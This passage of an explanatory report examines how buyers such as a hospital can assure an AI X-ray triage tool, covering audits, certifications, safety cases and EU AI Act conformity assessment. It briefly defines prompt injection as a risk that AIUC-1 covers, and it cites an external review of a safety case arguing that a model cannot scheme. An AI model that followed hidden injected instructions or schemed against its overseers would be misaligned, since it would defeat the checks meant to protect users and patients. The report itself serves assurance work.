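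A common argument for documentation is that nobody can interpret or repeat a test without it. The Transparency Index supports this. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, so readers cannot tell how much of any of the scores was due to memorisation. A test score is itself a claim in a document, and these scores are less useful without the missing details.

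This reply justifies only some documents. To interpret a vendor's test, the hospital needs a record of what the test covered, who decided the right answers, and how the vendor kept the test data out of training. It does not need an account of the vendor's values or a list of its committees. Other documents are worth having when somebody relies on what is in them, as patients rely on the consent records, and when an assessor can check them.

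Amironesei and Dunietz suggest that writing down how the tests cover the intended uses can also reveal cases that nobody has tested. They add that staff often behave differently when they expect others to see their decisions. Both effects are plausible and give a developer reason to write documents, but they don't give a buyer reason to believe them.

Even a hospital that tests the tool on its own X-rays needs a record of which version it tested, and needs to be told reliably whenever the vendor changes it. Wan and colleagues found that all 13 companies published a log of changes, but six, including Amazon and Meta, did not disclose how they number and retire versions. If the X-ray vendor disclosed as little, the hospital could run a good test in March and not know in June whether the result still applied to the tool it was using.

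## What do checks on the organisation add, and what do certificates cover?

The hospital's March test may no longer apply in June if the vendor has changed the tool since. The vendor may also have tested the change badly or forgotten to tell the hospital. A process audit examines how an organisation makes, tests and reports such changes.

### What a process audit examines

An auditor visiting the X-ray vendor might begin by checking that a named person has the authority to stop a release, and asking whether they have ever used it. The auditor would then read the vendor's record of risks, which should list those that matter for this tool, such as ranking a collapsed lung as routine, and name someone responsible for each.

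To check change control, the auditor picks changes from the vendor's log and looks for test results and an approval dated before each release. Suppose the log lists several hundred changes and the auditor finds proper test results for all 25 drawn at random. Using the same calculation as for the X-rays earlier, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that less than about 11 per cent of the changes were untested. That is useful, but 25 records are too few to rule out an occasional lapse.

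Monitoring happens partly at the hospital. The auditor would ask whether anyone compares the tool's rankings with what radiologists later find, how large a drop in performance would trigger action, and who would act.

Complaints are harder to check, because a patient whose X-ray went to the bottom of the queue probably doesn't know that software put it there. An empty complaints log is therefore weak evidence that the tool has harmed nobody. The auditor would ask whether the hospital tells patients about the tool, and whether staff can connect a complaint about a late diagnosis to the ranking of that patient's X-ray. Redress for a justified complaint could be an urgent scan, an apology or compensation. A good auditor would also follow a few complaints to the end to see whether the hospital looked for other patients affected by the same fault.

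Advocates of process audits think testing alone misses too much. Kim and colleagues, drawing on work by Abeba Birhane and others, argue that auditors' focus on model outcomes has kept them from understanding AI systems within the organisations that run them. They see this as one reason audits seldom lead to anyone being held accountable.

A better argument for checking the vendor, at least for a hospital, is that the hospital cannot yet test future versions of the tool. It may be signing a five-year contract, and the best evidence it can get now about next year's version is how the vendor develops and releases software. Testing each new version when it arrives would give better evidence, but whether that happens depends on the vendor's process for announcing changes and the hospital's process for responding to them.

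As Nessler and colleagues pointed out, good practice does not guarantee a good model. A sound release procedure gives the hospital reason to expect the vendor to catch a bad version, but it does not measure how often the tool misses disease.

### A trial on two AI projects

Kim and colleagues designed a framework for outside assessors and tried it on two real projects. It has four parts:

- A responsibility matrix sets out how far each group of people, from leaders to affected communities, should be involved at each stage of the work.
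- An interview protocol contains questions for each group about how it met those responsibilities.
- A maturity matrix grades each aspect of the work as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading, with separate grades for process and outcome.
- A report template sets out the findings, an overall grade and recommendations.

One aspect in the maturity matrix is whether the system fits the way the organisation works. On process, a team is lagging if it never considered how people do the task today. For the top grade, it needs agreement on how the system will fit into or change existing procedures. On outcome, the project is lagging if current practice beats the AI system in every relevant respect. A hospital that worked through these questions before buying an X-ray tool might have noticed that faster reports help little if the next scan comes no sooner, a problem LungIMPACT later revealed.

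The overall grade also depends on whether the assessors had enough access to judge the system. A company that withholds its files therefore gets a poor grade, whereas a less careful report might leave a gap.

The first project was a tool for tagging business documents at a private firm with more than 1,000 employees. The researchers interviewed four people who had worked on the tool, after the firm had withdrawn it. Leaders had wanted to show that the business was "doing something in the AI domain", and pushed the project forward with little evidence that it was technically feasible. The team did not properly consult the staff who were meant to use the tool. One designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". The tool was poorly received in testing and the firm never deployed it.

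The second was a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance, and it was still being tested. The researchers interviewed seven people, three of them end-users. Three successive teams had worked on the model, and staff turnover had left gaps in what people knew about both projects. One end-user wanted to know how the model affected people downstream, but had no way to find out. The same end-user found it hard to answer questions about work done long before, a general weakness of relying on interviews.

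An accuracy test would have revealed none of this, because a document tagger can tag every document correctly and still be useless to the people it was built for. But the people interviewed about the tagger already knew it had failed, so the trial does not show that an assessor would have predicted the failure. The researchers also did not interview any of the tagger's intended users or anyone who needed housing. The housing project is the fairer test, because the researchers wrote the first version of the maturity matrix partly from the tagging interviews.

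The largest gap is in assessing outcomes. The researchers collected no data, performance figures or documents from either project, although the framework tells assessors to collect data, code, models and documentation. The trials therefore tested the framework mainly as a process audit. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and note that outsiders often cannot get such material unless a law requires its disclosure.

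The researchers also interviewed six experts: three from financial services companies, two lawyers from the car industry and a director of a non-profit. After a ten-minute presentation, most thought the framework sound and usable. Three warned of mistakes, for instance because assessors differ in skill and judgement, and one of them said these could be "quite severe". Another expert found the framework too general. One of the lawyers could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance, because internal teams often know the business and the system better. The six were giving first impressions of a framework they had not used, and the researchers had found them through their own contacts. A university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance, partly funded the research.

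Kim and colleagues do not claim that good process causes good outcomes. They say that showing their framework works would require a randomised study over several years. Researchers would use the framework to find problems, help organisations fix them, and compare the resulting systems with those of organisations that did something else. Until someone does this, a buyer should treat a good grade for process as a finding about how people worked.

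### How an organisation gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

The best-known certificate for AI processes is based on ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can apply, so both the vendor and the hospital could hold one. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit after a good deal of preparation.

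1. The organisation defines the scope of its management system: which activities, sites and AI systems it covers. The vendor might choose "development of appointment software at the Leeds office". The resulting certificate would be genuine, but the X-ray tool would fall outside it.
2. The organisation assesses its risks and chooses controls to deal with them. It lists its choices in a statement of applicability, with reasons for anything it leaves out. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), in *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, point out that the controls on managing data are among those an organisation can select or omit.
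3. In stage 1 of the audit, the certifier reviews the documents and the design of the management system.
4. In stage 2, the certifier examines whether the system works in practice, including how the organisation manages AI risks.
5. If the organisation passes both stages, it receives a certificate that lasts three years, subject to annual checks.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's AI management system, not the performance of any model, and an auditor can recommend certification without running a model. Naderi and colleagues work for the British Standards Institution (BSI), which sells this certification. They describe the object of assurance as "the organization and its AI management system". They contrast it with EN 18286, a European standard that requires companies subject to the EU's AI law to provide evidence for each AI system.

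A vendor that released a new version every month would release 36 during the three years that one certificate was valid. The auditors might look at the records behind a few. The certificate would give the hospital some reason to think the vendor had a procedure for all 36, but no information on how many urgent X-rays any version missed.

Certifiers have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO and IEC published in 2025 to supplement their general rules for firms that certify management systems. It covers, among other things, what auditors must know about AI, and accreditation bodies can use it to judge whether a certifier is competent. The US accreditation body ANAB had already accredited its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier in September 2024, according to the audit firm Sensiba, which received its own accreditation in May 2025. UKAS was still running a pilot in September 2025, but BSI's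 *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* now lists UKAS, ANAB and the Dutch body RvA as having accredited BSI for this work.

A hospital that receives such a certificate should therefore check who accredited the certifier, read the scope, and ask for the statement of applicability. If the vendor left out the controls on data, for example, the certificate is no evidence that the vendor obtained its X-rays lawfully.

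### Certificates and reports on sale in 2026

BSI also sells a service that examines the product, now called AI Performance. The UK government knew it as algorithm auditing and dataset testing. BSI tests a dataset and a model, using some measures from international standards, including those on classification performance, bias and the robustness of neural networks. Naderi and colleagues present the service as a complement to ISO/IEC 42001 certification. A vendor with both would have evidence about its procedures from the certification and about one version of its tool from the tests.

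BSI says the service is meant to validate that systems perform as intended "in real-world conditions". To judge whether a system would do so for its own patients, the hospital would need to know whose X-rays BSI used.

In October 2026, BSI added schemes for high-risk biometrics, large language model performance, and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). Biometric systems recognise or categorise people by features such as their faces, so the first scheme is irrelevant to a tool that ranks X-rays. The language-model scheme might suit a product that drafts radiology reports. The risk management scheme could be relevant to safe use, since a vendor that manages risk well should have considered what happens when the tool is wrong.

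Accountants in the United States issue SOC 2 reports, which give an opinion on a company's controls over its information systems, judged against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The report always covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date. A type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, and lists the accountant's tests and any failures, so a buyer who reads it carefully can learn more from it than from a certificate.

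None of these controls concerns whether a model can recognise pneumonia. A vendor could earn an excellent SOC 2 report by encrypting its files and promptly removing former employees' access, and still sell a poor X-ray tool. Umesh (2026) reported in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that the AICPA had opened a consultation on revising the SOC 2 criteria, which closes on 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

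AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using other software. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025. According to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, it has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. It covers risks that older certifications leave out, such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the agent reads.

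BSI describes AIUC-1 certification as a combination of adversarial testing and structured audit. BSI audits the operational controls, which cover governance, policies and processes. The Cloud Security Alliance lists tests for invented facts and unauthorised use of other software. *AIUC-1 Certification*, by Fin, a company that sells AI customer service agents, says a certificate covers a particular system or product for 12 months, with technical tests at least every three months. An AIUC-1 certificate is therefore closer to product certification than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is, and the frequent tests suit products that change often.

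CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists some controls that concern paperwork, such as a collection of model cards and datasheets for major systems, and guardrails against catastrophic misuse that a company may "implement or document". The data controls protect customers' data from leaks and from unauthorised use in training. They do not cover whether the vendor had the right to use the X-rays it trained on, though a hospital might assume they do.

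In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC launched an offering that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). Combining SOC 2 and AIUC-1 makes sense because an agent with access to a company's records can do damage through weak passwords as well as bad answers. However, the claim to be comprehensive covers only business risk, which may leave out harms that cost the vendor nothing, such as a patient's delayed diagnosis.

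The table shows how far each scheme would support the hospital's five claims. "Indirectly" means the scheme can cover a procedure that makes the claim more credible, without checking the claim itself.

| Scheme | Accuracy | Subgroups | Lawful training data | Accurate documents | Safe use on the ward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, held by the vendor | No | No | Indirectly | Indirectly | No |
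| ISO/IEC 42001, held by the hospital | No | No | No | No | Indirectly |
| BSI's AI Performance | Yes | Yes, for groups tested | No | No | No |
| BSI's October schemes | No | No | No | No | Indirectly, through product risk management |
| SOC 2 | No | No | No | Only the vendor's description of its system and controls | No |
| AIUC-1, for agents only | Partly | No | No | Indirectly | Indirectly |

The hospital's X-ray tool is not an agent, so AIUC-1 and the combined offering would be relevant only if the hospital bought a system that acted on the rankings, for instance by booking follow-up scans.

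No scheme in the table directly checks whether the vendor obtained its training data lawfully. The hospital would have to commission that check separately or rely on the vendor's contractual promise. The schemes also cover safe use on the ward poorly, mainly because it depends on the hospital. No vendor certificate can show whether this hospital's radiologists have time to question the ranking.

Buyers may find schemes easier to compare in future, because ISO and IEC are drafting guidance on designing conformity assessment schemes for AI systems. The German standards body, DIN, took public comments on the draft until 3 November 2026 (*ISO/IEC DIS 42007*, 2026).

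### The UK's options for quality marks

The hospital also has to decide whether to trust the assessor. The UK government wrote in its 2025 roadmap that the quality of assurance services was unclear. It cited a World Privacy Forum report which suggested that up to 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. Certifications for people who assess AI existed, but their quality was hard to judge, and no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any.

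The government considered three kinds of quality mark:

- Professional certification or registration would show that an individual has the skills to assess AI.
- Process certification would show that a particular method, such as a firm's way of testing for bias, meets a standard.
- Accreditation would show that an assurance firm is competent and impartial.

The government chose to start with the profession, mostly because it thought the market was not ready for the other two. Process certification can be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of computer products, approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the cost. Assurance firms also combine methods differently for each client, and best practice is still changing. The government worried that certifying a method too early would suggest a consensus that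 does not exist and make it harder for firms to improve the method later.

Accreditation needs standards to judge a firm against, and few suitable ones existed. General requirements would also be hard to write because assurance firms do such different work.

Starting with people avoids some of these difficulties, since a well-trained assessor can adapt as methods change. The government could also follow the example of the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets professional standards for cyber security. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, had called for a register of AI assurance professionals. But a professional scheme needs courses and qualifications, and somebody has to decide what the profession includes. Research for the roadmap with the Alan Turing Institute found that auditors must be able to evaluate effects on society as well as technical compliance. It also found that governance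 audits depend more on skills such as leadership, while technical assessments require deeper knowledge of AI systems. One qualification may not suit both kinds of work.

The government suggested certifying auditors first, because auditing is a relatively mature specialism. It left certification of AI products out of the plan. If the plan succeeds, the hospital will be able to hire a certified auditor to test the X-ray tool, but the tool itself still won't carry a government-backed mark. This order is reasonable, because a product mark would be worth little if nobody could tell which assessors were competent to award it.

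The roadmap gave the work to a consortium of professional bodies and organisations that deal with standards and accreditation. In its first year, the consortium was to develop a voluntary code of ethics, support a skills framework, and map the information assessors need from their clients. A certification or registration scheme was to follow, but the roadmap set no date for it. The Starmer government, which published the roadmap, left office in 2026, so the later steps depend on whether its successor keeps to the plan. For now, a hospital choosing an assessor has to look at the firm's earlier reports, its independence from the vendor, and any accreditation that covers the specific work it is offering.

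## How do safety engineers combine tests, data and records into one case?

The hospital could have a test report, counts of the training X-rays, a model card and certificates, and still not know whether to switch the tool on. Safety engineers combine such material in an assurance case, a structured argument that connects each piece of evidence to a stated claim. If the claim is that something is safe, they call the argument a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries, including aerospace and defence, have since adopted them.

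Safety engineers start an assurance case with a top claim about a particular system in a particular setting. They divide it into smaller claims, explain why these together establish the top one, and keep dividing until test results or records can directly support each of the smallest claims. They also list the assumptions that the argument relies on but does not prove. A case for the X-ray tool might assume that radiologists eventually read every image, including those at the bottom of the queue. If they stopped, the top claim could be false even though all the evidence was sound.

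Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, with different shapes for claims, evidence and assumptions. A reader can then remove one piece of evidence and see which step no longer follows. This is a good way to find out whether the argument needs the training data or the paperwork.

### AMLAS, from scoping to deployment

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for trained models. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out its six stages. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through an example, a camera system that detects stop signs for a self-driving car.

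1. **Scoping.** Engineers start with the hazards of the whole system and decide which of them the model has to control. The sign detector must find a stop sign in 95 per cent of video frames taken within 80 metres of it. In a hospital, this requirement would depend partly on whether a clinician independently checks the tool's output.
2. **Safety requirements.** Engineers translate the requirement into a score that they can measure on a model, and say in what conditions the model must achieve it. The sign detector needs a score of at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign. The score blends missed signs, false alarms and misplaced signs, so engineers also have to show that 0.90 is enough to meet each original requirement.
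3. **Data management.** Developers specify what data they need, gather them, and check the result against the specification.
4. **Model learning.** Developers train several candidate models, keep a log of their choices, and pick one that meets the requirements on internal test data.
5. **Verification.** Testers who are sufficiently independent of the developers try the chosen model on data the developers have never seen. They look for realistic cases that might break it, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.
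6. **Deployment.** Engineers check that the model still works on the equipment that will run it, and plan how to monitor it. During the deployment of a system for diagnosing prostate cancer, users of AMLAS found a hazard that the designers had missed: the system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue.

If a later stage produces poor results, the team returns to an earlier one. For example, if a detector fails in bright sunlight, the team may need to add more pictures taken in those conditions or change the requirement.

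The data management stage calls for requirements on the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. For a tool that diagnoses from X-rays in UK hospitals, Hawkins and colleagues suggest requiring images representative of the machines those hospitals use. If a tool must handle images rotated by up to 15 degrees, developers can add copies of each image rotated in one-degree steps. Accuracy often depends on the labels. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye disease in which the same model made 30 per cent fewer errors when the specialists who labelled the images settled their disagreements by adjudication instead of majority vote.

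Developers have to produce a report explaining why data that meets the data requirements should be good enough, a log of how they gathered and altered the data, and the results of checks on the training, internal test and verification sets. The data can rarely cover every situation. For example, 43 kinds of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction make 16,856 combinations. Hawkins and colleagues therefore ask developers to identify the gaps and explain why the model can still be safe.

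They also write that data alone cannot guarantee that a model meets its safety requirements. In an AMLAS case, verification shows that the model meets them, and evidence about the training data adds confidence in how the developers produced it. Test data have a more direct role, and the 2025 version of AMLAS requires engineers to argue separately that these data are sufficient to check the requirement in the setting where the model will operate. Without that claim, a good test score does not support the conclusion that the model meets the requirement.

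*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a braking system that detects pedestrians, and counts 34 items of evidence that the process generates. Other teams have applied it to systems for treating sepsis and detecting wildfires. These projects show that engineers can follow the method, but not that it makes systems safer. Paterson and colleagues claim only that there is some evidence the method is applicable, and their open questions include how to justify data requirements on safety grounds.

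### A small case for the X-ray tool

Suppose the hospital's top claim is that using version 3.2 of the tool to prioritise adult chest X-rays leaves patients with urgent conditions no worse off than the current queue does. Its case might have four parts.

| Part | Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Patients are no worse off if the tool flags 95% of urgent X-rays and radiologists read the rest within two days | Radiologists' analysis of possible harms; records of present waits | Staffing does not fall |
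| Test result | The tool flags at least 95% of urgent X-rays in a test | It flagged 2,910 of 3,000, or 97% | The hospital installs the version it tested |
| Test data | The test X-rays are representative of the hospital's, correctly labelled and new to the tool | Counts by age and machine; second readings of a sample; a search for the same patients in the vendor's training index | The vendor's index is complete |
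| Monitoring | Staff will notice and act if performance falls | A monthly comparison of rankings with radiologists' findings; the vendor's contractual promise to announce changes | Somebody has time to make the comparison |

The test result and the evidence about the test data together show that the tool meets the 95 per cent requirement at this hospital. The analysis of harms shows what that percentage means for patients, and monitoring shows whether the conclusion still holds after installation.

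Without the evidence about the test data, the fact that the tool flagged 2,910 of those 3,000 X-rays does not show that it will flag 95 per cent of the hospital's urgent X-rays. Half the test images could have come from patients who were also in the training set. If the tool flagged all 1,500 of those images, it flagged only 1,410 of the other 1,500, which is 94 per cent and fails the requirement.

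Or suppose all the test images came from two makes of machine, but a third make produces a fifth of the hospital's urgent X-rays. If the tool flags 97 per cent of urgent images from the first two makes, it has to flag at least 87 per cent of those from the third to reach 95 per cent overall. The case would contain no evidence on whether it does. Wrong labels could also hide failures. If the radiologists who labelled the images missed the same faint signs of disease as the tool, those misses would be scored as correct answers.

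Evidence about the training data matters less here. If the hospital collects recent X-rays for the test itself, it needs to know about the training set mainly to rule out overlap between the two. More detail about the training set helps where the test includes few cases. Suppose the test included 60 urgent X-rays from patients over 90 and the tool flagged 58 of them. The true rate for this group could still be as low as about 90 per cent. If the training set included only a dozen patients over 90, the hospital would have good reason to test the tool on more X-rays from this group before relying on it. Thousands of such patients in the training set would be mildly reassuring, but would not make up for the small test.

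The case also does not cover whether the vendor obtained its training images lawfully, because the top claim is about safety. AMLAS likewise includes only requirements that affect safety. The hospital would need a second case to show lawfulness, with the vendor's contracts and consents as evidence.

### Why aviation added "learning assurance"

Makers of aircraft software conventionally earn approval by tracing requirements to code. They break down the aircraft's requirements into requirements for each system and then for its software. They show which code implements each requirement, and test that it does. They cannot complete this tracing for a neural network, because they can trace a requirement to the code that runs the network but not to the weights learned in training.

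The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore proposed "learning assurance". In its early guidance, quoted by Aviation Today (2021), EASA said the main challenge was to guarantee that a model trained on a sample of data would perform adequately on the data it receives in operation. EASA (2026) later told Asian and Pacific regulators that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process".

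The steps in EASA's concept papers resemble those of AMLAS. Developers plan the work, set requirements for the model, and collect and check the data. They then choose a training method, train the model and verify it. Next they convert the model to run on the aircraft's equipment, verify it again and integrate it with the other systems. Someone independent also reviews the data and the training. Engineers usually draw software development as a V, which descends from requirements to code and rises through testing. EASA draws a W because developers verify the model twice, once after training and once after conversion.

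Learning assurance is not yet mandatory. EASA's second concept paper came out in March 2024, and in November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications linked to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a draft third concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. Comments on the draft closed on 12 August.

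*Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) reports criticism that engineers can verify some of EASA's objectives only by experiment and others not at all. Learning assurance replaces part of the old chain from requirement to code with a weaker link, made up of checks on the data and statistical evidence about the model. It can still produce useful specifications. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) applied a framework based on EASA's process to a system for avoiding mid-air collisions, and produced a more detailed description of its operating conditions than earlier work had. The added detail makes it easier to see which conditions are missing from the data.

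### Medical devices and bank models

The hospital worries that the vendor will keep changing the tool. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this problem in its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which explains how a manufacturer can get future changes approved in advance. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will manage data, retrain the model and test each new version, and assesses the risks. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that if the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new marketing application for each one. The plan is similar to an assurance case for versions that do not exist yet, so it depends heavily on the manufacturer following its own procedures.

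The FDA's broader guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers a device's whole life and includes an example model card. It is still a draft, and the FDA has put the final version on the lower-priority B-list of its guidance agenda.

US bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on models in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* divides validation into three parts. To check a model that predicts loan defaults, a bank would examine the model's design and the choice of data, compare its predictions with the defaults that followed, and monitor whether changes in the market or the customers had made the model less reliable. The hospital can also compare predictions with outcomes, because radiologists eventually read every X-ray and can record which rankings were wrong.

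Banks that buy models face the same difficulty as the hospital, since vendors may not hand over code or data. The supervisors still consider it sound practice for a bank to understand a vendor model's development data as well as its performance. But the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the agencies that issued the guidance, states that supervisors will not criticise banks for failing to follow the guidance. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative AI and AI agents, though the agencies plan to ask for information about both.

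Unlike AMLAS, the bank guidance does not call for one argument that connects all the evidence. A bank can therefore have a sensible file on data, good results and a monitoring plan even if no one has checked whether the results cover the customers it now lends to.

### Do cases only confirm what their authors believe?

A vendor that writes the safety case for its own tool has already decided that the tool is safe, and wants to sell it. It can choose claims to fit its evidence and stop looking for problems once the argument seems complete. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues report a similar complaint from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead.

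One remedy is to have outsiders look for flaws in the argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) accepts that bias and conflicting incentives can weaken cases that developers write themselves. It recommends that reviewers list the ways they think the system could cause harm, compare their list with the developer's, and then check every step of the argument for defeaters, which are reasons the step might fail. The reviewers also wrote counter-cases, which argue for the opposite conclusion. For the X-ray tool, a counter-case might argue that radiologists stop reaching the bottom of the queue in busy weeks, so a patient the tool ranks wrongly waits far longer than before. The reviewer would then ask for reading times from the busiest weeks.

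This is a good answer to Greenblatt's objection if someone other than the vendor does the review. Leaving out the argument wouldn't remove the vendor's bias, because the vendor would still choose which evidence to collect. A written argument at least gives critics specific steps to challenge.

Feakins and colleagues also propose building the case throughout development instead of just before release. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions to reduce risk, not because it passed its tests. The comparison supports extending assurance beyond testing and certifying the model, but engineers can predict the effect of a design change much better for an engine than for a trained model. Records of careful design are therefore weaker evidence that a model is safe, and testing has to provide more of the evidence.

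### Models with no single purpose

Paterson and colleagues write that AMLAS is mainly for traditional machine learning rather than large language models. Its scoping stage requires a defined system, a known setting and a list of hazards. A general-purpose model may draft radiology reports in one setting and write software in another, so its developer cannot say which data would be relevant or complete for every use.

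Developers and researchers have responded by narrowing the top claim. A case can cover one hazard across many uses, for example by claiming that the model cannot help with a novel cyberattack. Feakins and colleagues describe templates from the UK AI Security Institute for such cases, but object that the cases rely too heavily on tests run shortly before release, which mainly show that the developer did not find a problem. They would add evidence from earlier decisions, such as whether the developer changed the training to limit dangerous knowledge. This would help explain why the model lacks the ability, but the developer would still have to test whether the change worked.

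Alternatively, whoever deploys the model can write a case about one application. A hospital that bought an assistant to draft radiology reports could define the setting, list the possible errors and test the assistant on its own patients' images. The company that trained the underlying model would probably not disclose enough about its data for the hospital to complete the data management stage. The hospital would then have to rely on its own tests and on radiologists checking each draft, and state in the case that it had no evidence about the training data.

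## What do laws make assessors examine?

A company may have to describe its training data to a regulator even if it refuses to describe them to a hospital. The European Union's AI Act covers data, documents and management as well as the finished system. China requires providers of generative AI to check samples of their training data. New York City's law on hiring tools concerns only whom a tool selects. A California law requires developers to publish a description of their training data but does not assign anyone to check it. Legislators choose a law's scope for political and practical reasons as well as technical ones, so a broad scope does not prove that broader examination works better.

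### What the EU AI Act requires of high-risk systems

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, credit scoring and border control. The second covers products, and safety components of products, that already need an outside assessment under the product safety laws listed in Annex I. The X-ray tool would very probably be in the second group if the vendor sold it in the EU, because EU law treats software that informs diagnosis as a medical device and normally requires an outside body to assess it.

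The European Parliament and the Council amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, but kept the main rule on data. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires the data for training, validation and testing to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also take account of the place and setting where people will use the system. The vendor, which the Act calls the provider, must manage how it collects, labels and cleans the data. It must also look for gaps in the data and for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against those biases.

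The provider must also address where the data came from and, for personal data, why they were first collected. Hospitals presumably took the vendor's training X-rays to treat patients. Data protection law determines whether the vendor could reuse them, but an assessor who knows the original purpose knows which permissions to ask to see.

Nessler and colleagues feared that a rule requiring representative data could stop a vendor from adding extra X-rays of very old patients to correct a weakness. The final wording allows this, because the data need only be "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, several datasets can meet the requirement in combination, and the Act requires measures against bias, such as adding these X-rays. They also complained that the draft set no level of quality for a test to check. That complaint still applies, because the Act requires an appropriate level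 of accuracy but gives no number.

Article 11 makes the provider write technical documentation, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what it must contain. For the X-ray tool, the file would include:

- the version of the tool and its intended purpose;
- datasheets describing the training images, where they came from, how the vendor selected them and who labelled them;
- the expected accuracy, both overall and for specific groups of patients, with an explanation of why the chosen measures are appropriate;
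- test logs and test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible;
- changes that the vendor has planned in advance, and its plan for monitoring the tool once hospitals are using it.

This covers far more than the basic NIST template. With a signed test report, an assessor also has a named person to question. Since the Omnibus, small and medium-sized firms and slightly larger companies may give the same information on a simplified form, which the Commission must design and outside assessors must accept.

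The vendor's organisation is in scope too. The European Commission's *Article 17* requires a quality management system with 13 elements. These include procedures for testing, managing data, handling changes and reporting serious incidents, and a framework that makes named managers and staff responsible for each element. Vendors may carry out these duties in proportion to their size, but small vendors must still reach the level of protection that the Act requires.

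The Act therefore goes further than the extended reading of AI assurance, but not as far as the wide one. A hospital that uses the X-ray tool has its own duties, such as assigning competent people to oversee it, but no assessor has to visit the ward before the vendor can sell the tool. The check also happens before anyone can know how the tool affects patients there.

### Self-assessment or a notified body

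Under the first of the Act's two procedures, the provider assesses itself. As the Future of Life Institute's *Annex VI* sets out, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. It examines its technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements. It also checks that its development process and monitoring plans match that documentation. In ISO/IEC's terms, this is a first-party check that ends in a declaration.

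The second procedure involves a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out such assessments. The kind of system determines which procedure applies, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* and the July amendments.

| High-risk system | Procedure | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems in Annex III | The provider's choice if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications; otherwise Annex VII | Provider or notified body |
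| All other uses in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit | Annex VI | Provider |
| Products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | The product law's own procedure, with parts of Annex VII added | Whoever the product law requires; for the X-ray tool, very probably a notified body |

In most of the Annex III categories, no outsider examines the system before it goes on sale. The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to these uses, but it has to consider how well self-assessment protects people and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The need to consider capacity suggests that the present division partly reflects a shortage of assessors, not only a judgement that hiring tools are safer than face recognition.

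The European Commission's *Annex VII* gives a notified body access to the system in stages:

1. It assesses the quality management system and reads the technical documentation.
2. Where relevant, and only as far as its work requires, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data. It may have to use a remote connection.
3. It can demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
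4. It can ask for the trained model, including the relevant parameters, only if it gives reasons and has exhausted all other reasonable means of verifying conformity. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply.

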